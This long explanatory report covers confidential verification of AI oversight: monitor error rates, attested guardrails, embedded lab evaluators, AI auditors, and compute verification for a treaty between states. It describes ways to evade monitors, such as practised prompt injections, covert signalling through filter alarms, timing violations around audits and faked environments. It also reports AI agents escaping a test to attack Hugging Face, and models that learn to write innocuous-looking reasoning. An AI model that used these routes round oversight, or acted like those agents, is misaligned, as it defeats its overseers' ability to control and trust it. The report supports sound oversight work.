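Harmful conversations are so rare that most flags will be false even if the monitor is very accurate. As an illustration, suppose that a million conversations include ten harmful ones, and that the monitor detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average it produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true flags and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

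The chance that a flag is correct is 9.5/1,009.5, or about 0.9%. If each appeal takes 20 minutes, innocent customers will spend a total of about 333 hours clearing themselves, roughly two months' work for one person.

Appeals would have to work extremely well to leave a useful list. If 95% of innocent customers' appeals succeed and all guilty customers' appeals fail, 50 false flags remain alongside 9.5 true ones, so about five in six of the remaining flags are still false. For most of the remaining flags to be true, more than 99% of innocent customers' appeals would have to succeed.

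This means an oversensitive monitor creates many more appeals for each extra harmful conversation it finds. Suppose the company could raise detection from 95% to 99% by accepting false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%. It would find 0.4 more harmful conversations on average, and about 9,000 more harmless ones would need an appeal.

A second automatic check would help more. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would reduce the 1,000 false flags to one and keep nine of the ten harmful conversations. Independence is hard to achieve, because any model is likely to flag the toxicologist's question. Looking for clusters of flags in one account should also help, although a toxicology department would produce a cluster too.

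Some real classifiers are far less accurate than the one in this example. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety model with 8 billion parameters, on a set of chats that included toxic ones. The model caught 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 110,000 false alarms. This is only a rough guide, because Llama Guard 3 is small by current standards and detecting toxic language is different from detecting weapons-related content. An AI company that proposes a plan should have to show its classifier's error rates on conversations like the customer's before the customer signs.

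### Proof that a safeguard ran

Jin and colleagues measured those error rates to show how little a valid attestation can mean. Their system, proof-of-guardrail, is for cases where a developer claims that a safeguard checks their AI agent's answers, but users can't verify this because the developer keeps the agent's design secret. Here the developer is the watched party and the users are the relying parties.

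The developer starts a TEE containing a public program that includes the safeguard, then loads the private agent into the TEE. The program controls everything that goes in and out of the agent. For each answer, the TEE signs a statement that covers the program, the question and the answer, and the user can check that statement.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They simulated a developer who altered the safeguard's code, the signed statement or the answer, and verification caught all 210 attempts. Generating answers and running the safeguard took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, but still only about 19 cents an hour.

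The proof shows that the program applied the safeguard, but not that the safeguard worked. If Llama Guard 3 had missed an unsafe answer, that answer would still have come with a valid proof. The safeguard also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. In their tests, the public program called Llama Guard through an outside service that the attestation didn't cover.

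The drug company, by contrast, needs proof that no scan ran except the one it signed. Attestation can prove this for scans inside the TEE, just as it can prove that a safeguard ran.

### Customers who don't mind being caught

Verifiably-scoped monitoring assumes that each side would cheat if it could but doesn't want to be caught. It also assumes that the hardware can be trusted and that the model classifies familiar kinds of input correctly. The assumption about cheating fits a drug company and its AI supplier quite well, since both have reputations to protect. It doesn't fit a criminal with stolen credentials, who is one of the most important people for the scan to find but loses little if the AI company closes the account.

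Such a person could practise on a copy of the monitor and then hide a prompt injection in a conversation. As a defence, the designers suggest listing several models in the plan and having the TEE choose one at random. If an injection fools only one of four models and the TEE chooses again for each conversation, the chance that ten harmful conversations all get through is (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million. An injection that fools three of the four would get all ten through about 6% of the time, so the defence depends on the models having different weaknesses.

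Each side could also check for injections with its own secret filter, which the other side couldn't practise against. But a side could use its filter's alarms as coded messages. For example, the AI company could write its filter to report an injection whenever a conversation mentions a certain unannounced drug. Even if the drug company won its appeal, the AI company would already know that the conversation had mentioned the drug.

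A closed monitor would be harder to practise against than an open-weight one, but it could send the same kind of message. To reduce that risk, the parties could use five closed models, each from a company in a different country, and release only the majority's verdict, so that at least three would have to collude.

The prototype has tested little of this. It runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE on commercially available hardware, and outsiders can compare its attestation with the published code. But it is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and a restart may erase the plans. In the example, Alice uploads her own messages, so she could leave some out. Under the proposal for AI companies, the company would record and encrypt the messages. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the guarantees has tried to. A successful run also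 doesn't show how often a disguised question would get past the scope check.

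## Repeated outside audits of AI developers

An outside body might want to know whether an AI developer keeps its safety promises, while the developer fears that its training methods will reach a competitor. A single inspection soon goes out of date because developers constantly change their models and code, but few would give outsiders permanent access to everything. Outside bodies have instead tried running approved code on a company's data and sending people into its offices for a limited time. An AI auditor that could return every week has been designed but not built.

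### Sending code instead of people

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run the pilots closest to an automated audit. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the method, which uses the open-source library PySyft.

1. The owner loads its real data onto a server it controls, along with mock data in the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the mock data and uses them to write and test the audit code.
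3. The auditor sends the code to the owner, which reads it and approves or refuses it.
4. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real data and the auditor downloads only the result.

The US government has long done something similar in its research data centres. A researcher with special clearance enters a secure building without any electronics, writes the code for an analysis and leaves without taking anything out. An employee later reviews the code, runs it and sends the researcher the result. PySyft lets researchers submit code for this kind of review without travelling to a secure building.

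*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two pilots. In one, in 2023, researchers working with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, tested whether the video platform Dailymotion's algorithm favoured highly suggestive videos. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion read the researchers' code and let it run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately boost suggestive videos. Because they never saw the data, the project needed no lengthy legal review.

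The other pilot simulated an evaluation in which both sides have something to hide. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a model anyone can download, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, supplied biology questions from a public dataset. OpenMined put both into a TEE that ran only the evaluation code Anthropic and the institute had approved. Anthropic couldn't read the questions in the TEE, and the institute couldn't copy the model from it. The evaluation took under two hours. Because neither the model nor the questions were secret, the pilot tested the approval procedure but gave nobody a reason to attack it.

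In February 2025, Beers and Toner thought extending this to the largest models would take a lot of engineering but no fundamental research. Fifteen months later, *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting hosted by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, still described confidential hardware as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, which need several terabytes of memory. This memory limit matters less for an audit of logs or training code, because only the monitor has to fit inside the TEE.

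Two other limits matter more for audits of AI developers. The owner could refuse any question in every deployment that Beers and Toner knew of, and they suggest that legislation may have to override some refusals. The auditor also has to write the code using mock data, before seeing any real data. That works for counting recommendations, but an auditor can't learn from mock data that engineers have been discussing a skipped safety test.

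### Evaluators inside the company

People can follow up on unexpected findings. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, used to review Anthropic's risk reports from a distance. For a 2025 review, it relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, according to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The evaluator found several new vulnerabilities, but METR (2026) concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

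Such placements have since become longer and more common, on terms that vary a good deal.

| Placement | Evaluators | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One from METR, three weeks | Some monitoring and security systems | Public summary; the 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff got a redacted copy |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One each from METR and Redwood Research, three weeks | Escorts on site; company devices that never left the building | Broad summary; evaluators could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own |
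| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six from METR | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto by Anthropic; METR can publicly question redactions |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six from Apollo Research, four months | OpenAI pre-approves the staff they can talk to, and can withhold material | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |

The details of the summer placement at OpenAI come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Those of the October arrangement come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the November terms fall well short of that. For example, assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State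 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company needs outside evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This makes METR a traditional trusted third party, with the usual problem that it holds other people's secrets. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality into which it sorts information. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models, and in May they probed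 its servers and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, but METR (2026) counted both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that works inside several rival companies will become a more attractive target as its access grows.

Human evaluators also run out of time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test onto the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Semafor. That is about 72 transcripts per investigator per day, and many were millions of tokens long.

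So the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, the closest anyone has come to using an AI auditor in a real dispute about an AI developer. They warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One investigator added that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. Newer models may do better, and answering a narrow weekly question is easier than reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents. Still, this is a poor record for a system whose verdict can't be checked by the party relying on it.

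### What an AI auditor would add

Forethought's 2026 design tries to combine the privacy of OpenMined's method with some of the freedom of a human investigator.

1. The two sides jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer.
2. The auditor reads all the developer's data. If something important seems to be missing, it asks for it.
3. It forms hypotheses about each question, looks for evidence for and against them, and writes a report.
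4. Both sides receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes the data.

The report covers the auditor's conclusions and the quality of its access, including whether anyone tried to mislead it. The description of access is the more original part because it can show that files were missing, which a bare yes or no can't. For example, the auditor could report that the developer's training records stop in August.

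Human evaluators already do something like this. METR assesses whether it had adequate information for each major claim in an Anthropic risk report. Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these terms.

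However, a written report can leak far more than a one-word answer. Even a sentence about missing records may reveal that a certain project exists. The parties could reduce the report to a form with three answers (yes, no or unsure) and three grades of access (good, partial or poor). With nine combinations, each report would carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(9), or about 3.2 bits, and a year of weekly reports at most 165 bits. The developer could still receive the full explanation, so it would know what to supply next time.

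Deletion could also conflict with the law. From 2029, people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An encrypted record that only the developer can open, as in Rowstron's system, might be a compromise, but it is unclear whether regulators would accept it.

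### Positive and negative commitments

An auditor can give two kinds of assurance. A positive commitment is evidence that a specific check ran on specific data and produced a specific answer, while a negative commitment is evidence that nothing relevant happened anywhere else. As in the password audit, attestation and file fingerprints support only positive commitments.

A monitor's coverage can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the company's internal traffic from its more powerful AI agents was eligible for its own monitoring. The monitor therefore could not cover about 6% to 25% of that traffic, although OpenAI had good reason to want it covered.

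The proposal for verifiably-scoped monitoring suggests using an automated check to supply the positive commitment week after week, and occasional visits by a person with broad access to the developer's systems to supply the negative one. The proposal does not include a trial of such an audit, but one of its example questions, whether a lab trains on its models' written reasoning, shows how it could work.

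### One question, from the first visit to the return visit

Developers read their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask whether a lab penalises such reasoning, but the evidence is in training code that no lab wants to publish.

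On the first visit, an evaluator spends a few weeks at the lab, reading code and talking to engineers. She finds that the question is too vague. The lab trains new models to imitate worked examples that include reasoning, which is different from scoring a model on the reasoning it writes. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which programs called graders score a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some graders receive only the final answer, but others might receive the whole transcript because nobody thought to remove the reasoning. She and the lab agree to ask instead whether any score used in reinforcement learning that week depended on the text of the model's reasoning.

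The evaluator also learns where the evidence is. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, lists every training run. Other systems hold the graders' code and logs of the text each grader received. She turns the question into a plan for an automated check, which both sides sign. Before she leaves, she plants some violations to see if the check finds them. One of them should be a grader that receives a summary of the reasoning, since a search for the original text would miss the summary.

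Each week, a program in a TEE takes the list of runs directly from the scheduler, so the lab can't choose which runs to submit. Fixed code searches the graders' logs for reasoning text. A language model reads any grader code that has changed since the previous week and looks for indirect routes, such as the summary. The TEE then releases one answer and one grade for access. The lab can appeal any flag it thinks is wrong.

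The auditor could grade its own access partly by comparing the chip-hours the lab has available with the chip-hours used by the listed runs. Suppose the lab has 10,000 chips, which provide 1.68 million chip-hours a week, and the listed runs account for 1.6 million. The missing 80,000 chip-hours may be idle time and repairs, but they could also have run about 476 chips all week on something else. The auditor can't tell which, so it should grade its access as partial until the lab explains the difference.

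Some months later, the evaluator returns to check that the program still receives its data from the systems the lab actually uses for training. She looks for new clusters, new training software and ways to switch the check off. The visitors to OpenAI found two settings that could have turned off monitoring for new agents. She also looks for questions that nobody thought to ask on the first visit.

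A lab that knows when the auditor is coming can hide violations beforehand. Suppose instead that she has a one-in-thirteen chance of arriving in any given week, or about four visits a year. A lab that bypassed the check for four weeks would have a 27% chance of a visit during that time, rising to 88% if it did so for six months. Long violations are therefore risky, but a short one is a reasonable gamble for the lab unless it leaves traces in old logs.

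A weekly check would also help evaluators follow up on problems they find during their visits. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. An automated check could repeat the original attacks after every update and report whether any still worked.

An evaluator can check the negative commitment only as far as its access allows. At Anthropic, METR currently has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, which might be enough for this question. At OpenAI, the first phase of METR's work covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so a clean result would not rule out problems in the smaller runs.

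### How close this is to working

Forethought considers confidential monitoring technologically difficult because the most useful versions would need to be very reliable. It also says an institution actively manipulating its data is substantially harder to check than a cooperative one. It still recommends building prototypes now and suggests three early uses, which it calls low-confidence guesses.

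The legal application looks the most promising. In a lawsuit, each side has to disclose relevant documents but can withhold those protected by privilege, such as advice from its lawyers. An AI auditor could read the withheld documents and confirm that they all qualify. The set of documents is fixed and the rules for privilege already exist, so the auditor needs only a positive commitment. It wouldn't find a document that a party had left off its list of withheld documents.

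In a financial audit, a company could prove to investors that it is viable without showing them its detailed accounts. Completeness is harder to verify here because the company might omit a debt, although bank records could provide an outside check. Supply chains are probably the hardest of the three. A manufacturer could show that its products are ethically sourced without naming its suppliers, but the auditor would have to rely on certificates for factories it can't visit.

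Forethought suggests working with an existing law or audit firm, or buying one. For public institutions, it also proposes testing such tools on old cases whose internal documents later became public, such as the Enron emails. The same test would suit an AI auditor of companies, but any current model's training data includes accounts of Enron, so the model might give the right answer without finding it in the documents. A fairer test would use recently released files or documents from invented companies.

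Funding may be as much of an obstacle as reliability. Forethought expects the initial costs to be high and the benefits to be spread widely, which usually calls for philanthropic or government money. Human evaluators have attracted some commercial funding. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. But an evaluator that the developer picks and funds has little leverage to demand more access, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as already lopsided.

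### What such an audit would miss

An AI auditor that reads records can't find what nobody wrote down. If managers agree in a meeting to ignore a failed safety test, the logs may look normal. Employees are often the only source for such information, and for things an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. Forethought imagines that robot inspectors might one day visit offices and interview staff, but for now human auditors must do the interviews, and employees must feel free to talk to them.

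The auditor also can't see computers it doesn't know about. A developer could rent chips under another company's name, or have a contractor do the training. The chip-hour calculation would still balance, because it covers only the developer's own cluster.

A determined developer might go further and build a fake environment, with a working scheduler, plausible logs and a model that nobody really uses. A human visitor can walk down the corridor and ask people what they are working on, but an AI auditor receives only the data that comes through its connections. Forethought suggests a first prototype that tries to tell real environments from fake ones, with researchers measuring how often it succeeds.

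Some evidence is held outside the company. OpenMined points out that a social media company doesn't know whether a picture it recommended led a teenager to skip dinner. Similarly, an AI developer doesn't know how its chatbot affects someone after they close it. Finding out would mean combining the company's logs with other data, such as health records. OpenMined proposes doing this in a trusted execution environment (TEE) where each owner can veto any use of its data, so the owner of the health records could also block an auditor's question.

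An audit can leave out the most important questions. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four November assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An AI auditor with flawless judgement and complete access would not check this either if the developer had agreed only to the same questions.

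## Verifying an agreement between states on AI development

A company that deceives an auditor has to worry about courts, customers and its own staff, whereas a government that breaks a treaty can order its companies to help and jail anyone who talks. Suppose the United States and China agreed to run only approved AI models in their large data centres, and never to use those models for covert influence campaigns. Each would want to check what the other's computers were doing, but would expect the other to use such checks for espionage. No such agreement exists, and nobody has built a complete system for verifying one. Nuclear weapons researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s, and their experience is mostly discouraging.

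### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Past arms treaties limited missiles and bombers, which are fairly easy to count. A treaty to dismantle warheads would require inspectors to tell a real warhead from a dummy. The radiation from a warhead's plutonium or uranium is good evidence that it is real, but a full measurement would also help inspectors work out the design, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

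The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation, analyses it internally and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two ways the device can decide what passes. It can check for agreed attributes. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which worked on this together from 1996 to 2002, chose three: the object contains plutonium, it has at most one part of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239, and the plutonium's mass is above an agreed minimum. Alternatively, the device can compare the object with a template, a recording from a warhead known to be real, such as one that inspectors picked at random from a missile. Measurements are quicker with a template, but the template is secret, so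 somebody has to store it safely.

A pass-or-fail result reveals only one bit, but each side has a reason to distrust the device that produces it. The country that owns the warhead fears that the device will leak the measurement, by design or through a malfunction. The inspectors fear that a hidden switch will make it pass a dummy. They could look for a switch by taking the device apart after the inspection, but by then it has handled secret data, and the owner won't let it leave. The American, Russian and agency experts thought the best solution was to build several copies, let the agency take one away to examine, and keep the others under seal. This works only if the copies are identical and the seals hold.

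By 2019, after thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics, so their own prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s that is old and simple enough to leave little to distrust. Its processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. The processor dates from the 1970s, before anyone had thought of such a device, so nobody could have planted a back door in it to defeat one. Hobbyists have since mapped every transistor.

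The prototype sorts gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compares the count in each band, *M*<sub>i</sub>, with the template's count, *T*<sub>i</sub>:

χ² = Σ (*M*<sub>i</sub> − *T*<sub>i</sub>)² / *T*<sub>i</sub>.

A low score means a close match. Kütt and Glaser have tested it only with weak radioactive sources in place of real warheads. They made 150 measurements of the correct object and 150 of one with a little extra caesium, and the scores clearly separated the two.

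Another approach hides the secret before any electronics can record it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment that sent neutrons through a test object together with a filter, so a detector could register only the combined effect of the two. Inspectors who don't know what is in the filter can compare two objects but can't work out what either contains.

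An AI monitor can't use either solution. A computer simple enough to map by hand can't run a useful language model. The monitor also has to understand the text of a conversation, so a filter can't hide that text from it. The monitor therefore has to run on a complex chip, and nuclear inspectors never found a way to trust chips of that kind.

### A system without a chip that both sides have to trust

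In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to get round this by having each state bring its own computers and comparing the computers' results. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international agreement to restrict advanced AI. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya invites experts to point out its mistakes. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the watched party is a government acting together with all its companies, and the relying party is another such government that wants to steal AI models.

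Cankaya assumes that neither state wants to be caught. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose twenty times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating, even a detection chance slightly above 5% should deter it. The system therefore doesn't need to stop every violation.

It records everything and checks a random sample afterwards. For a single request to an AI model, it would work as follows.

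1. The request reaches a group of a few hundred AI chips through a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies traffic, sits on that cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches and signs the hashes. Its circuits do only this and run no software, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits, so both states receive them. The watched state computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap sends nothing else.
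4. The watched state stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes contains.
5. Later, the relying state picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a secure evaluation environment inside the watched state's data centre.
6. The watched state supplies the matching traffic, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
7. Three small clusters of computers each check the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, then rerun the AI model to see if it gives the same answer. The watched state trusts one cluster, the relying state another and a third party the last.
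8. The clusters check the request and the answer against the rules of the agreement.
9. If all three reach the same result, the environment releases a disclosure in the agreed format. If there is no problem, this might only list the hashes it checked. Otherwise it could also point to the suspicious ones.

The hashes commit the watched state to its records before it knows which ones the relying state will ask for. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the same idea to warheads. Each one gets a "passport" of linked cryptographic commitments, and the other side can demand proof of selected entries without visiting the warhead.

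If the watched state can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a lie or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the clusters disagree, the two sides also investigate, and nothing leaves the environment.

Even so, the relying state could get secret data out by making its own cluster fail on purpose, since a missing disclosure is itself a signal. Each failure can leak one bit, so the states would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

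### Getting the same answer twice

Rerunning a model on the same request can produce slightly different results, because AI chips round their calculations and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. An honest state might therefore appear to be cheating, and a dishonest one could hide messages in the variation.

Cankaya's solution is to record whatever affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original chip's arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The method still has to work at reasonable speed for models hundreds of times larger.

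The relying state may also have to do the rerun on fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. It can give such a chip the request but withhold the answer that the watched state claims to have produced, so that a rigged chip can't copy it. It can then compare the two answers on a simple computer of its own.

### Hidden channels and hidden memory

A tap captures only what passes through its cable, so the watched state might try to send results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes an air gap, which leaves the chips with no connection to the outside except the tapped cable, and would back it up with filters on the power lines, radio jamming and guards.

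Cankaya argues that keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 11 megabytes of text a day, roughly two million words, which is enough for an influence campaign. Whether this limit is strict enough therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. The evaluation environment needs far stricter protection because it contains the relying state's own computers, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But it might fill only three racks, so it is easier to guard than a whole data centre.

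The watched state could also keep a forbidden model in a machine's memory between checks. To rule this out, the relying state can fill the memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it back at short notice. A machine that had kept something else would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of one group of chips would take tens of minutes and wiping its disks hours, and treats memory wiping as an optional addition to the taps. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run early experiments with the method.

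Training a model is harder to monitor than using it to answer requests. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or copy random samples from much faster cables. Engineers don't yet know whether they can sample those cables cheaply.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records are false, and the relying state checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest record, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

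*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of the records are false and the state checks 300 at random, the chance that it finds at least one false record is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Cankaya also gives results for other sample sizes.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
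| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But the same percentage of undetected cheating can mean far more cheating in a larger data centre. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day, and one per cent of that is 170 million requests.

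A state that sent a million forbidden requests a day would be violating the agreement with only 0.006% of its traffic. Checking a sample of 300 requests a day would have less than a 2% chance of finding a forbidden one on any given day, but a 99.8% chance over a year. Sampling therefore works well for catching cheating that goes on for months, but very poorly for catching a single dangerous act. A single request for help with a biological weapon would have about a one in 57 million chance of appearing in that day's sample.

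Small samples could also make zero-knowledge proofs practical. In an experiment that Cankaya cites, proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one chip, so three chips could produce about 300 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would require ten times as much computation. With such proofs, the relying state's computers would not have to process the secret data. But the proofs would show only that the watched state ran the computation it declared. To show that the computation's purpose was allowed, the watched state would also have to prove what a monitor concluded about it.

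### Where ordinary code is enough

The sampling formula assumes that a check detects every violation it encounters. This is reasonable for most of the steps, because ordinary code can do them.

| Task | What does it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and hashing traffic | Fixed circuits | Ordinary taps are on sale; the treaty version is a design |
| Matching records to hashes | Ordinary code | Standard technique |
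| Rerunning the computation | Ordinary code and AI chips | Demonstrated with a small model |
| Checking that the model is on the approved list | Ordinary code | Simple once the rerun works |
| Telling training from other work by power use and temperature | AI monitor | Early demonstration |
| Deciding whether to approve a new model | AI monitor or human experts | Argued only |
| Recognising a forbidden purpose | AI monitor | Argued only for treaties |

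In an early demonstration, Hausenloy and Li had a version of Claude judge what kind of work a computer was doing from its power, memory and temperature data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected such classification to be difficult if a state was trying to disguise its work. Rerunning the computation avoids much of this guesswork.

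Rerunning a computation cannot establish its purpose. Suppose the sample contains a request for 500 messages about a foreign election, each in the voice of a different voter. The request might come from an influence campaign, or from a researcher who needs examples to train a detector. The monitor sees the text but not how it was used. It could judge better if it also saw the user's other requests, so the relying state would sometimes need to check long stretches of traffic instead of isolated records.

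Using three clusters doesn't make such judgements more reliable. If they all run the same monitor, they will all make the same mistake. If each runs a different one, they may disagree about an innocent request, and under Cankaya's protocol any disagreement blocks the disclosure and leads to an investigation. The states could avoid this by having every cluster run all the agreed monitors. If the same monitor then gave different results on different clusters, that would suggest tampering or a fault, while disagreement among the monitors would only show that the case was hard. The states would still have to agree on which monitors to use and which countries they could come from.

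A monitor that misses half of all violations would reduce the 95% in the example to 78%. The relying state could make up for this by checking 600 records instead of 300, but only if the misses are random. If the watched state found a wording or a prompt injection that always gets past the monitor, checking more records would not help.

False positives may be an even bigger problem. If the monitor flags one innocent record in a thousand, 300 checks a day will produce about 110 false accusations a year between two nuclear powers. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. But if the states get used to false alarms, a state that cheats can pass off a real violation as another false alarm. Cankaya says they need a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until it is clear whether the cause was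 error or malice, but does not specify one.

The relying state can recheck stored traffic with a newer monitor, so a watched state that fools today's monitor still risks being caught by a later one. This requires the watched state to keep its traffic until then or be able to reproduce it.

### Whether rival states can rely on TEEs

Cankaya's system needs new equipment in every data centre. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) already exist and can attest to the program they are running without that equipment. Researchers disagree about whether this attestation is of much use between rival states.

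*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues for trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a near-term verification tool. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to show customers that nobody can read their AI conversations. A treaty inspector could use nearly the same attestation to check that a data centre runs an approved model with the agreed safeguards. Companies have a commercial reason to make this technology secure and easy to audit, so governments wouldn't have to pay for all the work or force companies to do it.

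Gloria Z also raises serious objections to attestation, which depends on secret keys that the chip's manufacturer puts into the hardware or vouches for. Anyone who can obtain or certify such a key can forge a statement about any program. The large manufacturers of these chips are American, so if China relied on attestations from American data centres, it would have to believe that Washington could not make a manufacturer certify a false key. For the United States to rely on attestations from American chips in China, it would have to believe that Chinese engineers could not extract the keys, and China would worry about back doors in the chips. The same fears defeated the information barriers, which used far simpler electronics.

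Even a valid attestation covers only one program, and the same machine could run a second, forbidden program in a separate TEE. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips whose operator hides 1% of its capacity. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the hidden 1% performs 10<sup>17</sup> per second and would take about 116 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

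The objection about physical access became much stronger in October 2025, when researchers published a cheap physical attack that defeated the latest TEE protections from all three chipmakers (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) confirms that the attack exposed encrypted data, but the company plans no fix because it never designed its TEE to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It had already acknowledged that two earlier attacks could reach the keys that sign attestations.

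The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud provider that locks its server rooms and has little reason to attack its own customers, but it doesn't help against a state that owns the server room. For company audits, Imamura advises keeping the machine with a host that has no reason to cheat. In an agreement between two states, that would mean putting the machine outside both countries or having them guard it jointly.

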